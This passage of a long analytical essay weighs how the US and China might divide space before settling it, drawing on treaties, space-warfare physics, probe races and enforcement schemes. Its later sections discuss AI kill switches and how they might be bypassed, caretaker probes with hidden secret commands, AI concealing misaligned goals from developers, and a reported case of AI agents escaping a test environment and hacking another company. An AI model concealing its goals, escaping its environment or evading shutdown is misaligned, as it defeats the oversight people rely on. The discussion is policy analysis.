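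All of these states belonged to NATO and needed one another against the Soviet Union. If Britain had seized Norwegian oil, it would have wrecked the alliance over something it could simply buy, so the line was well within the range where neither side gains by fighting. NATO members still used force against each other in other disputes. In the same years, British warships and Icelandic patrol boats rammed each other over fishing limits, and Iceland won, partly by threatening to close a NATO base.

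The North Sea lines held even though the value of the shares surprised people, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to divide galaxies before surveying them. But the lines did not face a large change in power, because Britain could have overwhelmed Norway as easily in 1975 as in 1965.

### Frozen claims in Antarctica

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. In 1952 Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party trying to land at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims and reserved the right to make their own.

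The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 left territorial claims unresolved. Under Article IV, no country gives up its claim, and none may make a new claim or enlarge an existing one. Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken any claim, so a government gains no legal advantage by building research stations. Members also agreed to ban military bases and to let one another's observers inspect any station at any time.

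This is close to what a pause before settling space would need, because it reduces the reward for getting there first. It also survived the 1982 war between two claimants, Britain and Argentina, over the Falkland Islands. British forces removed an Argentine station from Southern Thule, about 60 kilometres north of the treaty area, but did not extend the fighting into Antarctica.

The treaty has also lasted through a large shift in power. China joined in 1983, when its economy was about 6% the size of America's at market exchange rates. By 2023 it was about 64%. China has built five stations and has made no territorial claim. New members may vote once they do substantial research, which has given rising powers a reason to join instead of challenging the treaty from outside. The number of voting countries has risen from 12 to 29.

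No country has yet had much to gain by breaking the Antarctic Treaty's freeze on territorial claims. Mining under kilometres of ice would cost far more than mining elsewhere, and a 1991 protocol bans it except for scientific research. From 2048 any voting member can ask for a conference to review that protocol. The freeze left the old claims in place, so if the treaty collapsed, the original seven countries could revive them, and stations might matter a great deal. A country that expects this could already be choosing where to build its stations with that in mind.

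### Article II and the Moon

The Outer Space Treaty went further than a freeze on claims. Under Article II, space "is not subject to national appropriation" by a claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in January 1967, when either could still have landed people on the Moon first, so the ban gave both the kind of insurance that Moorhouse recommends to rival powers today. The Americans landed first, in 1969, and planted a flag but claimed no territory. Congress passed a law stating that the flag was only a symbol. The ban was easy to obey because no one could make money from owning part of the Moon.

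Any division of space among states would have to deal with Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, which bans national appropriation. A majority of the treaty's more than 110 parties could amend it, but the amendment would bind only the countries that accepted it. The others would keep their right under Article I to free access to every part of a celestial body. The dividing powers could instead withdraw from the treaty with a year's notice. But many lawyers think the ban has become customary law, in which case it would still bind them. Withdrawing would also give other countries less reason to respect the dividing powers' shares.

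America and China might try to avoid claiming ownership. America could promise never to send probes towards one half of the galaxies, and China could promise to avoid the other half. These promises would not be claims of sovereignty, but if they left each country with half the universe to itself, other countries could reasonably call that appropriation by other means. Galaxy tickets for individuals would raise a similar problem, because governments would have to issue and protect them, and Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their citizens do in space.

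The current dispute is about much smaller things. The United States holds that Article II covers resources only while they are in the ground, so a company may own the ice or metal it extracts. It passed a law to this effect in 2015, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar ones. The Artemis Accords, which NASA launched in 2020 as principles for exploring the Moon and beyond, contain the same view. That year NASA also tried to establish a precedent by agreeing to buy small amounts of lunar soil from four companies, one of which asked for a dollar.

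The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, objects that extraction implies ownership, which it thinks the treaty plainly rules out. The American reading seems defensible to methodical lawyers on both sides, because the treaty does not mention mining, and fishing crews own what they catch in seas that belong to nobody. More than 50 countries have signed the accords, but not China and Russia, which are planning a lunar base of their own. A United Nations working group on space resources is due to finish in 2027. As of 2026, there is no agreed rule and no court that must hear a dispute.

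The Moon's south pole, where permanently dark craters hold ice, is the most likely place for one. The accords allow "safety zones" around a country's operations, which others should not enter without coordinating first. The zones are supposed to be temporary and to confer no ownership. But a zone around the best ice would keep rivals out for as long as the work lasted, and Brazil's history suggests that a later treaty might recognise whoever was there.

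### What a handful of cases can support

A different choice of examples could easily support a more hopeful conclusion than the 1939 case does. In 1818 Britain and the United States drew a border along the 49th parallel from the Lake of the Woods to the Rocky Mountains, through country that few of their citizens had seen. The border is still there, even though the United States later outgrew both Britain and Canada. None of the agreements discussed here released territory in tranches, so they offer no evidence about that compromise.

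The deals that lasted best have so much in common that it is hard to tell whether good drafting protected them or whether nobody had a strong reason to break them. The North Sea, Antarctic and space agreements all date from after 1945, when nuclear weapons had made war between great powers far more dangerous and conquest had become less acceptable. Antarctica and the Moon were also not worth much to anyone.

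None of the cases includes the kind of shift that sceptics fear, in which one of two equals pulls far ahead of the other, as in Alexander's and Moorhouse's examples. China's economy grew tenfold relative to America's, but this took 40 years and brought the two closer to equality. Germany's advantage in 1941 was much smaller than in those examples and proved too small to win the war, but it was still enough to break the deal.

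The two kinds of failure also need different remedies. To restrain a signatory, the others have to penalize reneging or keep it from getting too far ahead. To deal with outsiders, the signatories have to give them a reason to join, as Antarctica's voting rule does, or be strong enough together to keep them out. Spain and Portugal had few serious rivals at sea when they signed the Treaty of Tordesillas in 1494, but the Dutch Republic, which later took so much from Portugal, did not exist until almost a century afterward. The United States and China might think they could keep outsiders out, since no other country is close to them in AI, but a long reflection could give new powers a hundred times as long to appear.

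## Whether distance would protect the shares

The Dutch could reach Portugal's clove islands in months, but a fleet would need millions of years to cross from one large galaxy to another. Some writers hope that such distances would protect each party's share even if nobody enforced the treaty. Whether they would depends on the offence-defence balance, which is the resources needed to seize something compared with those needed to protect it. If a settled region takes far more resources to seize than to hold, its owner doesn't need to be as strong as its rivals to keep it.

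### War between galaxies

Millidge (2025) argues for this view in detail in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*. Millidge, an AI researcher, imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light years apart. In each galaxy, a civilisation has already reached the limits of technology and harnessed all the stars.

The attacker could use lasers, which give no warning because no message can outrun the beam. A laser powered by a whole galaxy might deliver 10³⁵ watts, enough to tear the Earth apart in a few thousandths of a second. But the attacker has to aim using light that left the target 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It would still hit stars and planets, whose paths are predictable, but a habitat that changed course at random every few thousand years could be almost anywhere by the time the beam arrived.

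Projectiles can steer towards moving targets, but they travel slower than light. At 90% of light speed, a projectile from Andromeda would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from its launch. Each kilogram would carry as much energy as 28 million tonnes of TNT, but the defender could deflect the projectile instead of absorbing that energy. A sideways push of one metre per second, a year before impact, would make it miss by 31,500 kilometres, more than twice the width of the Earth. A laser could provide the push by vaporising a little of the projectile's surface, and could blind its sensors so that it couldn't correct its course. Attackers would probably send swarms that dodge at random, but Millidge still expects the defence to need far fewer resources than the attack.

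An invading ship also has to stop. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated that a fusion rocket would need a starting mass of 13.6 tonnes to bring a 30-gram payload to rest from 80% of light speed. Its exhaust would point towards the defenders, and a large fleet might have to brake for thousands of years in full view.

All of these advantages depend on how far apart the two sides are.

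| Distance between the parties | Age of the attacker's information when a laser hits | Warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| Earth to the Sun | 17 minutes | 55 seconds |
| The Sun to the nearest star | 8.5 years | Under 6 months |
| Across the Milky Way | 200,000 years | 11,000 years |
| The Milky Way to Andromeda | 5 million years | 280,000 years |

Defence would still have other drawbacks. The safest civilisation Millidge describes removes the hydrogen from its stars and spreads it among billions of moving habitats. This wastes some energy and slows down any large mind whose parts are far apart. An owner who wanted as much computing as possible would prefer dense, fixed structures, which are the easiest to hit.

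*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, a physics review of the essay, finds that several steps are faulty but that the main conclusion may still hold. For example, Millidge suggests sheltering behind a black hole, but the black hole's gravity would focus light there. The lasers also look harder to build than the essay implies. An infrared beam from a mirror a few thousand kilometres wide would spread over millions of kilometres before it reached Andromeda. To focus the beam on a spot a few hundred kilometres wide, the attacker would need an array roughly as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. That helps the defender a little, although a beam powered by a galaxy would be deadly even when spread over millions of kilometres.

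*Space races* (Sandberg 2018) assumes that nobody can take resources that someone else has claimed. One reason it gives is that a defender could destroy the resources before an invader arrived, so the invader would lose whatever it had used in the attack. This threat requires a defender who is already there, and it would deter an attacker that wanted the resources but not one that simply hated its neighbour.

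The expansion of the universe would protect the shares most completely. Two galaxies 10 billion light years from us in opposite directions are 20 billion light years apart, so on Ord's figures nothing leaving one of them today could ever reach the other. In about 100 billion years, every cluster of galaxies held together by gravity will be cut off from the rest. The Milky Way and Andromeda, however, will remain within reach of each other. Millidge also warns in *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) that a change in our understanding of cosmology could dramatically change these predictions. If dark energy is weakening, as the DESI results suggest, galaxies might stay within reach of one another for much longer.

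### Closer neighbours

Millidge's conclusion is much weaker for shorter distances. Between neighbouring stars, or between two factions sharing a galaxy, offence and defence are "much more finely balanced", with perhaps a small advantage for the defender. An attacker could also slip a few self-replicating probes into a galaxy and let them build weapons there. The owner of a whole galaxy could treat any unexplained factory as hostile, but that would be harder if another faction legally owned half the factories.

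The location of each party's share would therefore matter as well as its size. If each party received whole galaxies in one large region of the sky, few of its galaxies would be next to another party's. Dividing the Milky Way star by star would be much riskier, even if each side got exactly half.

Analysts disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage even in Earth orbit, where people already have satellites and weapons. *Offensive Dominance in Space* (2024) argues that advances in military technology, and in moving and tracking objects in space, favour the attacker. Inkstick's *With Starlink Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that networks of thousands of satellites are shifting the advantage to the defender, since no single satellite matters much. The second argument resembles Millidge's case for dispersal. Nautilus points out that an all-out assault between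 planets might be difficult, but that one side could still bomb cargo ships, cut off supplies and jam radio signals until the other gave up.

Strong defences would also protect shares better after settlement than before it. Suppose that seizing a region takes five times as much force as holding it, so an owner is safe from any rival up to five times as strong. If two equal economies grew by 150% and 100% a year, as in Alexander's example, the faster one would be five times the size of the other in just over seven years. At 3% and 2%, it would take about 165 years. But once people have settled the galaxies and reached the limits of technology, each owner has only the matter and energy in its own share. Two parties with equal shares would then be roughly equal in strength, and neither could grow to five times the size of the other without first conquering more territory.

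This is the best reason to hope that an equal division, once in place, would last. In *War in space*, Wiblin similarly concludes from Millidge's essay that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it.

### Claims with nobody on them

During the pause, nobody has settled any of the space being divided. A party that owns 10 billion galaxies under the treaty has no lasers or sensors in any of them, and nobody there to destroy the resources before an invader takes them, so a rival only has to arrive first. The claims stay exposed for as long as the deliberation lasts. Meanwhile, all of the parties and their industry remain in one solar system, where a laser aimed from the other side could hit them within minutes. If distance does favour whoever holds a region, it will also protect a rival that seizes the region before its owner arrives.

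*Space races* considers two groups that set out from the same place at the same time. If each can see what the other is doing, the group with more resources wins everything by sending probes with the same mass and destinations as the other group's and using its extra energy to make them faster.

A small energy advantage is enough to reach a distant galaxy long before a rival, whereas on Earth a country with 2% more tanks can't expect to conquer the world. If one group can launch its probes at 86.6% of light speed and another has 2% more energy for each probe, the second group's probes would travel faster by only about 0.3% of light speed. But they would reach a galaxy 100 million light years away about 380,000 years earlier.

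The weaker group could send fewer, faster probes to the best targets. If the stronger group noticed, it could do the same, so the weaker one has a reason to launch early and in secret. A head start might not help if its probes were slow. A probe travelling at a tenth of light speed would take 1,000 years to reach a star 100 light years away. A rival that found out about the launch and had probes that travelled at 80% of light speed could launch them 875 years later and arrive at the same time.

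Resources from nearby stars could also determine who reaches distant ones first. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group starts with 80% of a solar system's resources and sends a probe 200 light years in 240 years. Its weaker rival would take 361 years to go there directly. If the rival first gathers resources from nearby stars and uses them to launch a faster probe, it can arrive after 214 years. To arrive first, it has to spend more than about 7 years but less than 40 gathering resources. A treaty that divided the galaxies but ignored the nearest stars would still allow this strategy.

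The richer group might lose its advantage if both groups could send probes at the highest speed that any probe can survive. Its extra energy would then be useful only for sending spare probes. Whether both groups could reach that speed depends partly on how much energy the launches require.

### Control of the Sun's output

Armstrong and Sandberg, both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated the energy needed to send at least two probes to every bright galaxy within reach. They assumed that a Dyson swarm, a collection of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, would capture a third of the Sun's output, and that the launchers would be 50% efficient. Their probes weighed between 5 kilograms and 35 tonnes at launch, and nearly all of that mass was for braking. The part that would land and start building weighed 30 grams, but they also considered a more conventional design of 500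 tonnes.

| Launch speed | Rocket used for braking | Bright galaxies within reach | Time to power the launches, 30-gram payload | Time to power the launches, 500-tonne payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Fission | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% | Fusion | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% | Antimatter | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

With the 30-gram design, a party that had a thousandth of the swarm could power the 80% fleet in 250 days. Powering the same fleet at humanity's present rate of energy use would take roughly 4 billion years. So a party needs far more energy than the Earth can provide to reach the other galaxies, but it doesn't need most of the Sun's output. With the 500-tonne design, a party with a thousandth of the swarm would need 11 million years, and a rival that controlled the rest could get nearly everywhere first.

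A party might also gain control of the Sun's output quickly. In *Eternity in six hours*, machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and turn the planet's material into more collectors, which power further mining. Dismantling the whole planet takes 31 years, but machines remove most of the material in the last four. The paper's assumptions imply that the amount of power collected nearly triples each year during the main period of growth. If two parties mined Mercury this way and one started a year earlier, that party would have about 73% of the collectors when the material ran out. A three-year lead would give it 95%. These figures depend on a guess that it takes five years to turn ore into a working collector, and faster factories would make a head start a bigger advantage.

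The leader could then stop others from launching by placing its own collectors closer to the Sun to shade theirs, or by turning its lasers on their launchers. The swarm's mirrors would be films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts, so neither side could easily armour them. Everything would also be within minutes of everything else, so the defender would have almost none of the warning that protects a distant galaxy.

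A party that kept to the pause too strictly could fall behind in the same way. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* argues that governments and companies might keep their defensive AI systems out of space, and that this could leave them unable to defend themselves. Industry in space has already begun to grow for commercial reasons. In *Escape Velocity*, Leicht describes work by Google, SpaceX and Nvidia on data centres in orbit, and thinks it is further along than outsiders usually assume. Satellites carrying AI chips don't themselves threaten any party's share of the galaxies, but these companies would have a head start if governments later allowed them to build a swarm.

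Dividing the Sun's energy equally would deal with part of this problem. But the parties would have to keep to that division through the years of fastest growth, when distance would not protect their shares.

### Sending caretakers ahead

The parties could shorten the period of exposure by sending probes to occupy their shares before the deliberation ends. Each probe would hold its territory, build only what it needed for defence and wait for instructions.

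A reader suggested something like this in the comments under Christiano's 2021 post. The ships would leave first, and when people on Earth had finished bargaining, they would send instructions with a cryptographic signature to prove they were genuine. Christiano thought this probably wouldn't be necessary, because he expected fast digital minds to have settled the main questions by then. If everything else failed, he expected the plan to be reasonably painless.

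Instructions sent long after the ships left could still reach them in flight. Suppose the ships leave at the start of a 10,000-year pause and travel at 99% of light speed. A signal sent at the end of the pause would catch them a little under a million light years from home, less than halfway to Andromeda. At 80% of light speed, it would catch them after 40,000 light years. Ships going to other large galaxies would receive their instructions before they arrived, and only those sent to nearby stars would have to wait for them.

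Caretakers couldn't occupy most of the shares before the deliberation ended. In 10,000 years, even the fastest would travel less than a tenth of the way across the Milky Way. Those still on their way would have a head start, but a faster fleet could overtake them. At close to light speed, a rival that launched 10,000 years later could reach a galaxy a billion light years away first if its ships were faster by 0.001% of the speed of light. Sending caretakers early would therefore protect the distant galaxies only if the caretakers travelled at very nearly the highest speed anyone would ever achieve.

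The parties would need advanced technology and a large part of the Sun's output to build such ships, so they would have to go through the dangerous years of industrial growth before the caretakers could leave. The scheme might reduce the period of exposure from thousands of years to a few decades, but power could shift fastest during those decades.

It would also change the pause, which would now delay only the decision about what the settlers should do, not settlement itself. A mistake in the design might spread to every galaxy in the fleet's path, and ships beyond half of Ord's limit could never report it. But owners could still decide later how to use their galaxies.

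Christiano's main worry about transmitting instructions was that somebody might compromise the people at home and so gain control of their ships. Later power could therefore affect the final shares even if every caretaker was loyal. A party that could defeat its rival on Earth, or just threaten to, could force the rival to send the code that handed over its galaxies. The caretakers could refuse all orders to give up territory, but then their owners couldn't trade it, and an attacker could still dictate what the caretakers did with the galaxies they kept.

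The reader also suggested putting copies of people's minds on the ships, so that the copies could deliberate for themselves. Christiano thought that anyone could easily buy a small part of every ship and send a delegate they trusted. The copies need not weigh much. *Eternity in six hours* estimates that 100 terabytes could record the connections in a human brain, and that the densest storage it considers, a diamond made from two kinds of carbon atom, would hold 5 × 10²² bits per gram. At that density, records of ten billion brains would weigh about 160 grams. Delegates could reject an order that seemed to have been given under duress, but they would have to judge events on Earth from old messages that the attacker might have written.

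### Telling a caretaker from a conqueror

Each party would also want to know that its rival's caretakers had no other purpose. Inspectors could examine the ships before launch, but this would be difficult because the payload would be tiny, and a few grams of storage could hide complete plans for an invasion. The reader who proposed the signed instructions noted that the parties might also be unable to check how a ship would respond to every possible message, so it might behave perfectly until it received a secret command.

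Inspectors could choose some ships at random and take them apart. If 10 ships in a fleet of 1,000 had secret orders, dismantling 200 would give inspectors about an 89% chance of finding at least one. If only one ship had secret orders, the chance would be 20%. That ship could copy itself on arrival, so random checks would be better at preventing mass cheating than at guaranteeing that no galaxy was lost.

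The parties would be safer if they designed one caretaker together, watched one another build every copy and put delegates from all sides on each ship. They would still need to prove that the caretaker's software did what they had agreed, and Forethought wants much the same proof before anyone builds a joint enforcer. Inspection after arrival would be no easier. Forethought notes that computers running copies of one person would probably look the same from a distance as computers running something else.

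Even an honest caretaker would have to be powerful. A probe that sat on an asteroid could mark a claim but couldn't defend it against a ship that arrived later and built an industry. To hold a star system, a caretaker would need sensors, lasers and a large supply of energy, which it could also use to attack a neighbouring system. The parties could forbid caretakers from building launchers, but a laser that can deflect a projectile can also push a small probe towards another star.

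### Findings that would change the answer

Engineers could answer some of these questions before anyone signed a treaty. If they built a working replicator that weighed a few grams, no party could win the distant galaxies just by owning most of the Sun's energy. If replicators turned out to need hundreds of tonnes of machinery, control of the Sun would matter much more, and a treaty would have to divide sunlight first.

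The highest practical speed also matters, because faster probes launched later could overtake earlier ones. At 99% of light speed, a grain of dust weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram could destroy one of Armstrong and Sandberg's unshielded probes, so they allowed for 40 probes per galaxy. Better measurements of the dust between galaxies, and tests of shielding, would show whether there is a speed that nobody can usefully exceed. Caretakers launched at that speed could keep their lead for the whole journey. If shields kept improving, a party that launched early would risk losing its galaxies to a party that waited and launched faster probes.

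The value of that lead depends on how long a new settlement takes to become defensible. Sandberg cites an estimate that it would take 40 years to put a star system's resources to use. If that is about right, arriving 10,000 years before a rival would probably be decisive, but a one-year lead would not.

The most important unknown is whether, within the solar system, a party with a tenth of the Sun's collectors could protect them from a rival with the other nine-tenths. If it could, an equal division of the solar system would have a wide margin for error, and each side might survive long enough to settle its share. If it couldn't, the stronger party could prevent the weaker one from launching at all. Millidge's analysis gives little reason for confidence, since it finds that young civilisations which depend on planets and fixed collectors are extremely vulnerable to a first strike.

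## What could hold a division during the pause

Until the parties have settled their galaxies, something other than distance has to protect their shares. In the bargaining model, a rising party A keeps to an equal split as long as a war would bring it no more than half of space, after subtracting what it would lose by fighting. An enforcement scheme can stop A's chance of winning from rising. It can make A lose more by breaking the treaty, so that the split survives a larger rise in that chance. Or it can prevent A from using its strength against B, however strong A becomes. Only the last kind would make the shares independent of power, and it is the hardest to build.

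### Growing in step

Moorhouse's paper for Forethought begins with balanced growth, in which the two powers agree to grow in proportion and each retaliates if the other grows too fast or grabs resources beyond its share. Both keep to the deal because each would lose more from years without cooperation than it would gain by cheating once. This works if each side can observe the other's resources and military capabilities, if no single act of cheating can be decisive, and if both are patient enough to care about future cooperation.

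The SALT and START treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, relied on similar reasoning. Each side checked the other's missiles by satellite and through inspections. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 also limited defences, so that each side stayed vulnerable and had less reason to attack. Moorhouse infers that two AI powers might want to preserve a way of disabling each other's systems. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) forecast one version of this, a form of sabotage they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

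Inspectors would have to be fairly accurate. The AI 2040 scenario caps growth at one doubling a year. Suppose one party secretly grows by 120% a year while the other obeys the cap. If each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined output, and each would lose a tenth of the prize by fighting, the cheating party could force a renegotiation of an equal split in a little over four years. Inspectors who could measure the size of each economy to within 10% would notice in the second year. If they could only estimate growth rates, they might make the same small error every year and miss the growing gap.

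Output may also be the wrong thing to measure. Moorhouse worries that a party could secretly amass the technologies it needs to break away. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises a similar problem with sabotage, since a government can't target a project it hasn't noticed.

Balanced growth would have to last as long as the pause. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, when Russia's economy was about a thirtieth the size of America's. Russia responded by abandoning START II, which had never come into force. New START expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended it. *Introducing Plan A* cites that record as another reason for finishing within a decade or two. It also predicts that chips and algorithms will improve until academic hardware can train dangerous AI, and that neither side could then rule out a few hidden supercomputers.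 To have a 90% chance of lasting a century, a pause would need an annual risk of collapse below about one in 950. For the same chance of lasting 10,000 years, the risk would have to be below about one in 95,000.

The threat of retaliation also weakens as the pause nears its end. Leskelä points out in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that higher stakes in a contest for expansion can mean fewer future dealings, because the winner may be able to eliminate everyone else. A party might therefore keep to the agreement for centuries while little is at stake, then cheat when the ships are ready.

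If balanced growth succeeds, an advance division adds little. Two parties that stayed equally strong could divide space after the pause. If war would cost each of them a tenth of the total, neither would accept less than 40%, so an advance division would settle only who gets the remaining 20%. If balanced growth fails by more than that margin, the stronger party can reopen the division anyway.

A division could still help persuade the leading country to accept balanced growth. The AI 2040 plan gives Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms that would attract Beijing are the ones most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. China could compensate America with a larger share of space. Suppose America has a 60% chance of winning a war today, and China offers it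 60% of the galaxies in return for being allowed to catch up. Once the two were equal, China would hold 40%, exactly what it could expect from fighting. If China had offered more, it would then have a reason to demand new terms.

### Deposits and hostages

A party could also hand over something valuable that it would lose if it reneged. Assadi describes a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries put large sums in escrow when they sign an environmental treaty, instead of promising to pay penalties later. Assadi thinks escrow could also secure a peace treaty. Cryptographic escrow services might eventually hold the money without a trusted bank, though their main users now are criminals, such as ransomware gangs.

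A deposit gives a party more to lose by breaking the treaty, so the division can survive a larger shift in power, but it still depends on how power is divided. If A deposits something it values as much as a tenth of space, an equal split that would have broken when A's chance of winning passed 0.6 will hold until that chance passes 0.7. For the split to hold at 0.95, A would have to deposit something it values as much as 35% of space.

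Rapid growth would also make the deposit trivial. If A deposits a tenth of its annual output and its economy then doubles every year, after ten years the deposit is worth about 0.01% of A's annual output. The parties would have to keep adding to it, and its holder would have to be able to refuse if a much stronger A wanted it back.

The AI 2040 plan tries to solve the first problem with hostages that grow with the economy. In the July 2026 interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explains that the hostages would be the data centres built after the deal, and each side would be able to destroy the other's. Each side could hold kill switches for the other's data centres, or the data centres could stand in third countries within the other's reach, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, both sides would lose their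 new computing power and return to roughly where they had started.

Weaker countries could use the same device. Davidson, in *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, considers countries such as Britain and Japan, which might keep supplying the United States with chips and chipmaking equipment in return for access to its best AI. They would worry that America might cut them off once it had superintelligence and no longer needed them. Kill switches on American data centres would let them retaliate if it did. Davidson also mentions putting the data centres in orbit, where they would be easy to attack.

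Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, shows how such a switch might work. Each AI chip would contain thousands of independent security blocks that check for a valid licence. The licence would carry a cryptographic signature, so the owner couldn't forge one, and match a random number generated by the chip, so the owner couldn't reuse an old one. A rival that controlled the signing key could shut down the chips by declining to issue new licences. Inspectors would have to check that every chip contained the blocks and that no factory was making chips without them.

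A switch of this kind destroys computing power but leaves the discoveries, weapons and factories already produced with it. If A had used its AI to invent a reliable missile defence, B could shut down every data centre in A and still be at a disadvantage. A might also learn to bypass B's switch while A's own still worked. A could then threaten B's computing power without putting anything comparable at risk, which could leave B worse off than if neither side had installed switches.

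Hostages also deter a grab for everything better than they deter a series of small demands. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, describes it as a stalemate in which each side can destroy the other's computing power if it is willing to lose its own. B might not be willing to lose its computing power over 1% of the galaxies, and A could ask for another 1% the following year.

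### States that bind themselves

Advanced AI might let a state make commitments it could not break. Moorhouse suggests that each side could hand control of its response to AI systems that would retaliate against any breach, even when retaliation no longer served a purpose. The Soviet Union is thought to have built a crude version, known as Dead Hand, to launch its missiles if a nuclear strike killed its leaders. An AI system could match its response to the size of the offence, so it could also punish a small one, such as a demand for 1% of the galaxies.

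This would give B the commitment that the declining side lacks in Fearon's model. When A's chance of winning reached 0.8, A could demand 70% of the prize instead of 90%. But B's share would still shrink as A grew, because the threat can only be as strong as B's ability to carry it out.

For B's half to stay safe however powerful A becomes, A would have to make its own forces enforce the division against it. Moorhouse imagines A installing the treaty's terms in AI systems that could do A enough damage to make reneging unprofitable. The punishment could grow as A did, since A's own forces would carry it out. Davidson has a less violent version, in which a country's superintelligence refuses to help it crush others but the country can still grow as rich as it likes.

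B would find it very hard to check this. Davidson notes that the commitment is only binding if America can't escape it by retraining the AI, switching it off, building a more powerful one, passing new laws or bombing the data centres where it runs. In practice, America would have to hand over military and political power for good. Inspectors would have to judge "who would win this civil war", which requires much more than examining how a company trained one model.

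Simpler devices are easier to inspect but can do less. Leskelä suggests that a tripwire connected to a weapon may be clear enough for everyone to understand, but that it can't represent a complicated contract or handle surprises. Unusual weather, for example, has already caused false alarms in nuclear warning systems. A tripwire could detect a missile launch, but it probably couldn't determine whether a mining colony had broken a treaty over galaxies.

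An important advantage of self-binding over balanced growth is that B can inspect A's systems at the start, while the two sides are still equal. If the systems then protect themselves from change, B doesn't need to stay strong enough to enforce the treaty. But A will build better AI during a long pause. Its guardian has to control those new systems or improve along with them, and each improvement needs another inspection. By then A's engineers and AI systems may be much better than B's. Leskelä expects such differences in ability to make intentions easier to hide, and adds that even a system with a perfectly readable design might have secretly changed something in its surroundings before the inspectors arrived.

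Timing may be just as difficult. One reader of Davidson's plan doubted that America could hand over control early enough to reassure other countries but late enough not to be reckless. In the AI 2040 scenario, governments wait to hand over control until about 2040, when they are very confident that their AI systems are aligned. *Introducing Plan A* explains that presidents and party leaders still set policy after the handover, but AI controls the nuclear weapons and refuses to fire them for anyone attempting a coup. Until the handover, the plan depends on monitoring and balanced growth.

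### An enforcer built by both sides

The parties could instead build an enforcer stronger than either of them. Moorhouse imagines the United States and China creating an impartial, AI-run military to enforce the treaty and otherwise keep order. The traditional objection to a world police force is that everyone would compete to capture it. AI controllers designed by both sides might be harder to capture, because in principle they could be tamper-proof and easy to verify.

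How strong the enforcer has to be depends on whether the parties keep their own armies. Suppose they do, that military strength is proportional to resources, and that the enforcer would fight on the weaker side. If A has twice B's resources, the enforcer needs a quarter of the world's total for it and B together to match A. If A has nine times B's resources, the enforcer needs 44%. Few countries would fund an army that large if they didn't control it.

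If the parties disarm, a small enforcer could be enough, just as a national government can usually overpower a company without owning half the economy. The enforcer would need access to factories and laboratories in both countries to detect rearmament early. Its effectiveness would not depend on A's growth, as any deposit's would, because A could become nine times as rich as B and still have no army to send against B's galaxies.

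The enforcer could expand along with the settlements. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes allowing ships to leave a star system only if they carry a copy of the enforcer. Giving the copies different designs would reduce the danger of a shared bug but make it more likely that at least one had a flaw. Once the galaxies had drifted out of one another's reach, the enforcers could switch themselves off.

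Forethought also wants the enforcers to accept new rules from legitimate authorities, for example after a vote. That is sensible for newly discovered dangers, but a party that gained votes by growing could also use it to change the shares without force. To prevent this, the treaty would have to rule out amendments to the shares while allowing other rules to change. *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, a report on legal tools for such agreements, describes a similar tension, in which the prospect of radical change is the reason to make agreements early but also makes them harder to write, because nobody knows what the transition will bring.

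A third possibility is to merge. Moorhouse suggests the two powers could combine functions they both perform, as European countries did with trade policy and, in many cases, their currencies. They could also develop frontier AI together, as Goldstein and Salib have proposed. If a merger went far enough, neither power could leave without crippling itself. But a merger would protect the division mostly by keeping either side from pulling ahead, as balanced growth does.

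### What inspectors can check

The schemes that could keep shares fixed while power shifts all rely on AI systems whose loyalty both sides can verify. Inspectors are much closer to being able to check how countries use computers than to being able to verify an AI system's loyalty.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) considers computing power one of the most promising things to monitor, because frontier AI requires it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) expects that within a few years, states will be able to verify each other's compliance with rules for AI data centres. According to the interview with Kokotajlo, the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and adding it to a new data centre would raise the centre's cost by perhaps 0.1% to 1%.

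That would help a great deal with balanced growth and kill switches, but it would not show what an AI system would do after 200 years in charge of an army. Kokotajlo warns of hidden failures, in which a capable AI realises that its goals differ from those its developers intended and conceals this until it no longer needs to. Testing may not reveal this. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, and Kokotajlo thinks future systems with longer-term goals could fail much more ambitiously. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are building emergency brakes, but researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

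A jointly built enforcer also has to be free of sabotage by either builder, and sabotage can be hidden even in short programs. Assadi cites the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, which asked programmers to write inspection software for a nuclear disarmament treaty. The code had to look honest to expert readers but let one country cheat. The winning program changed how many bytes it analysed, so that an object containing very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. A language that allows mathematical proofs about code might have prevented that trick, though the two sides could still misunderstand what they had agreed to prove.

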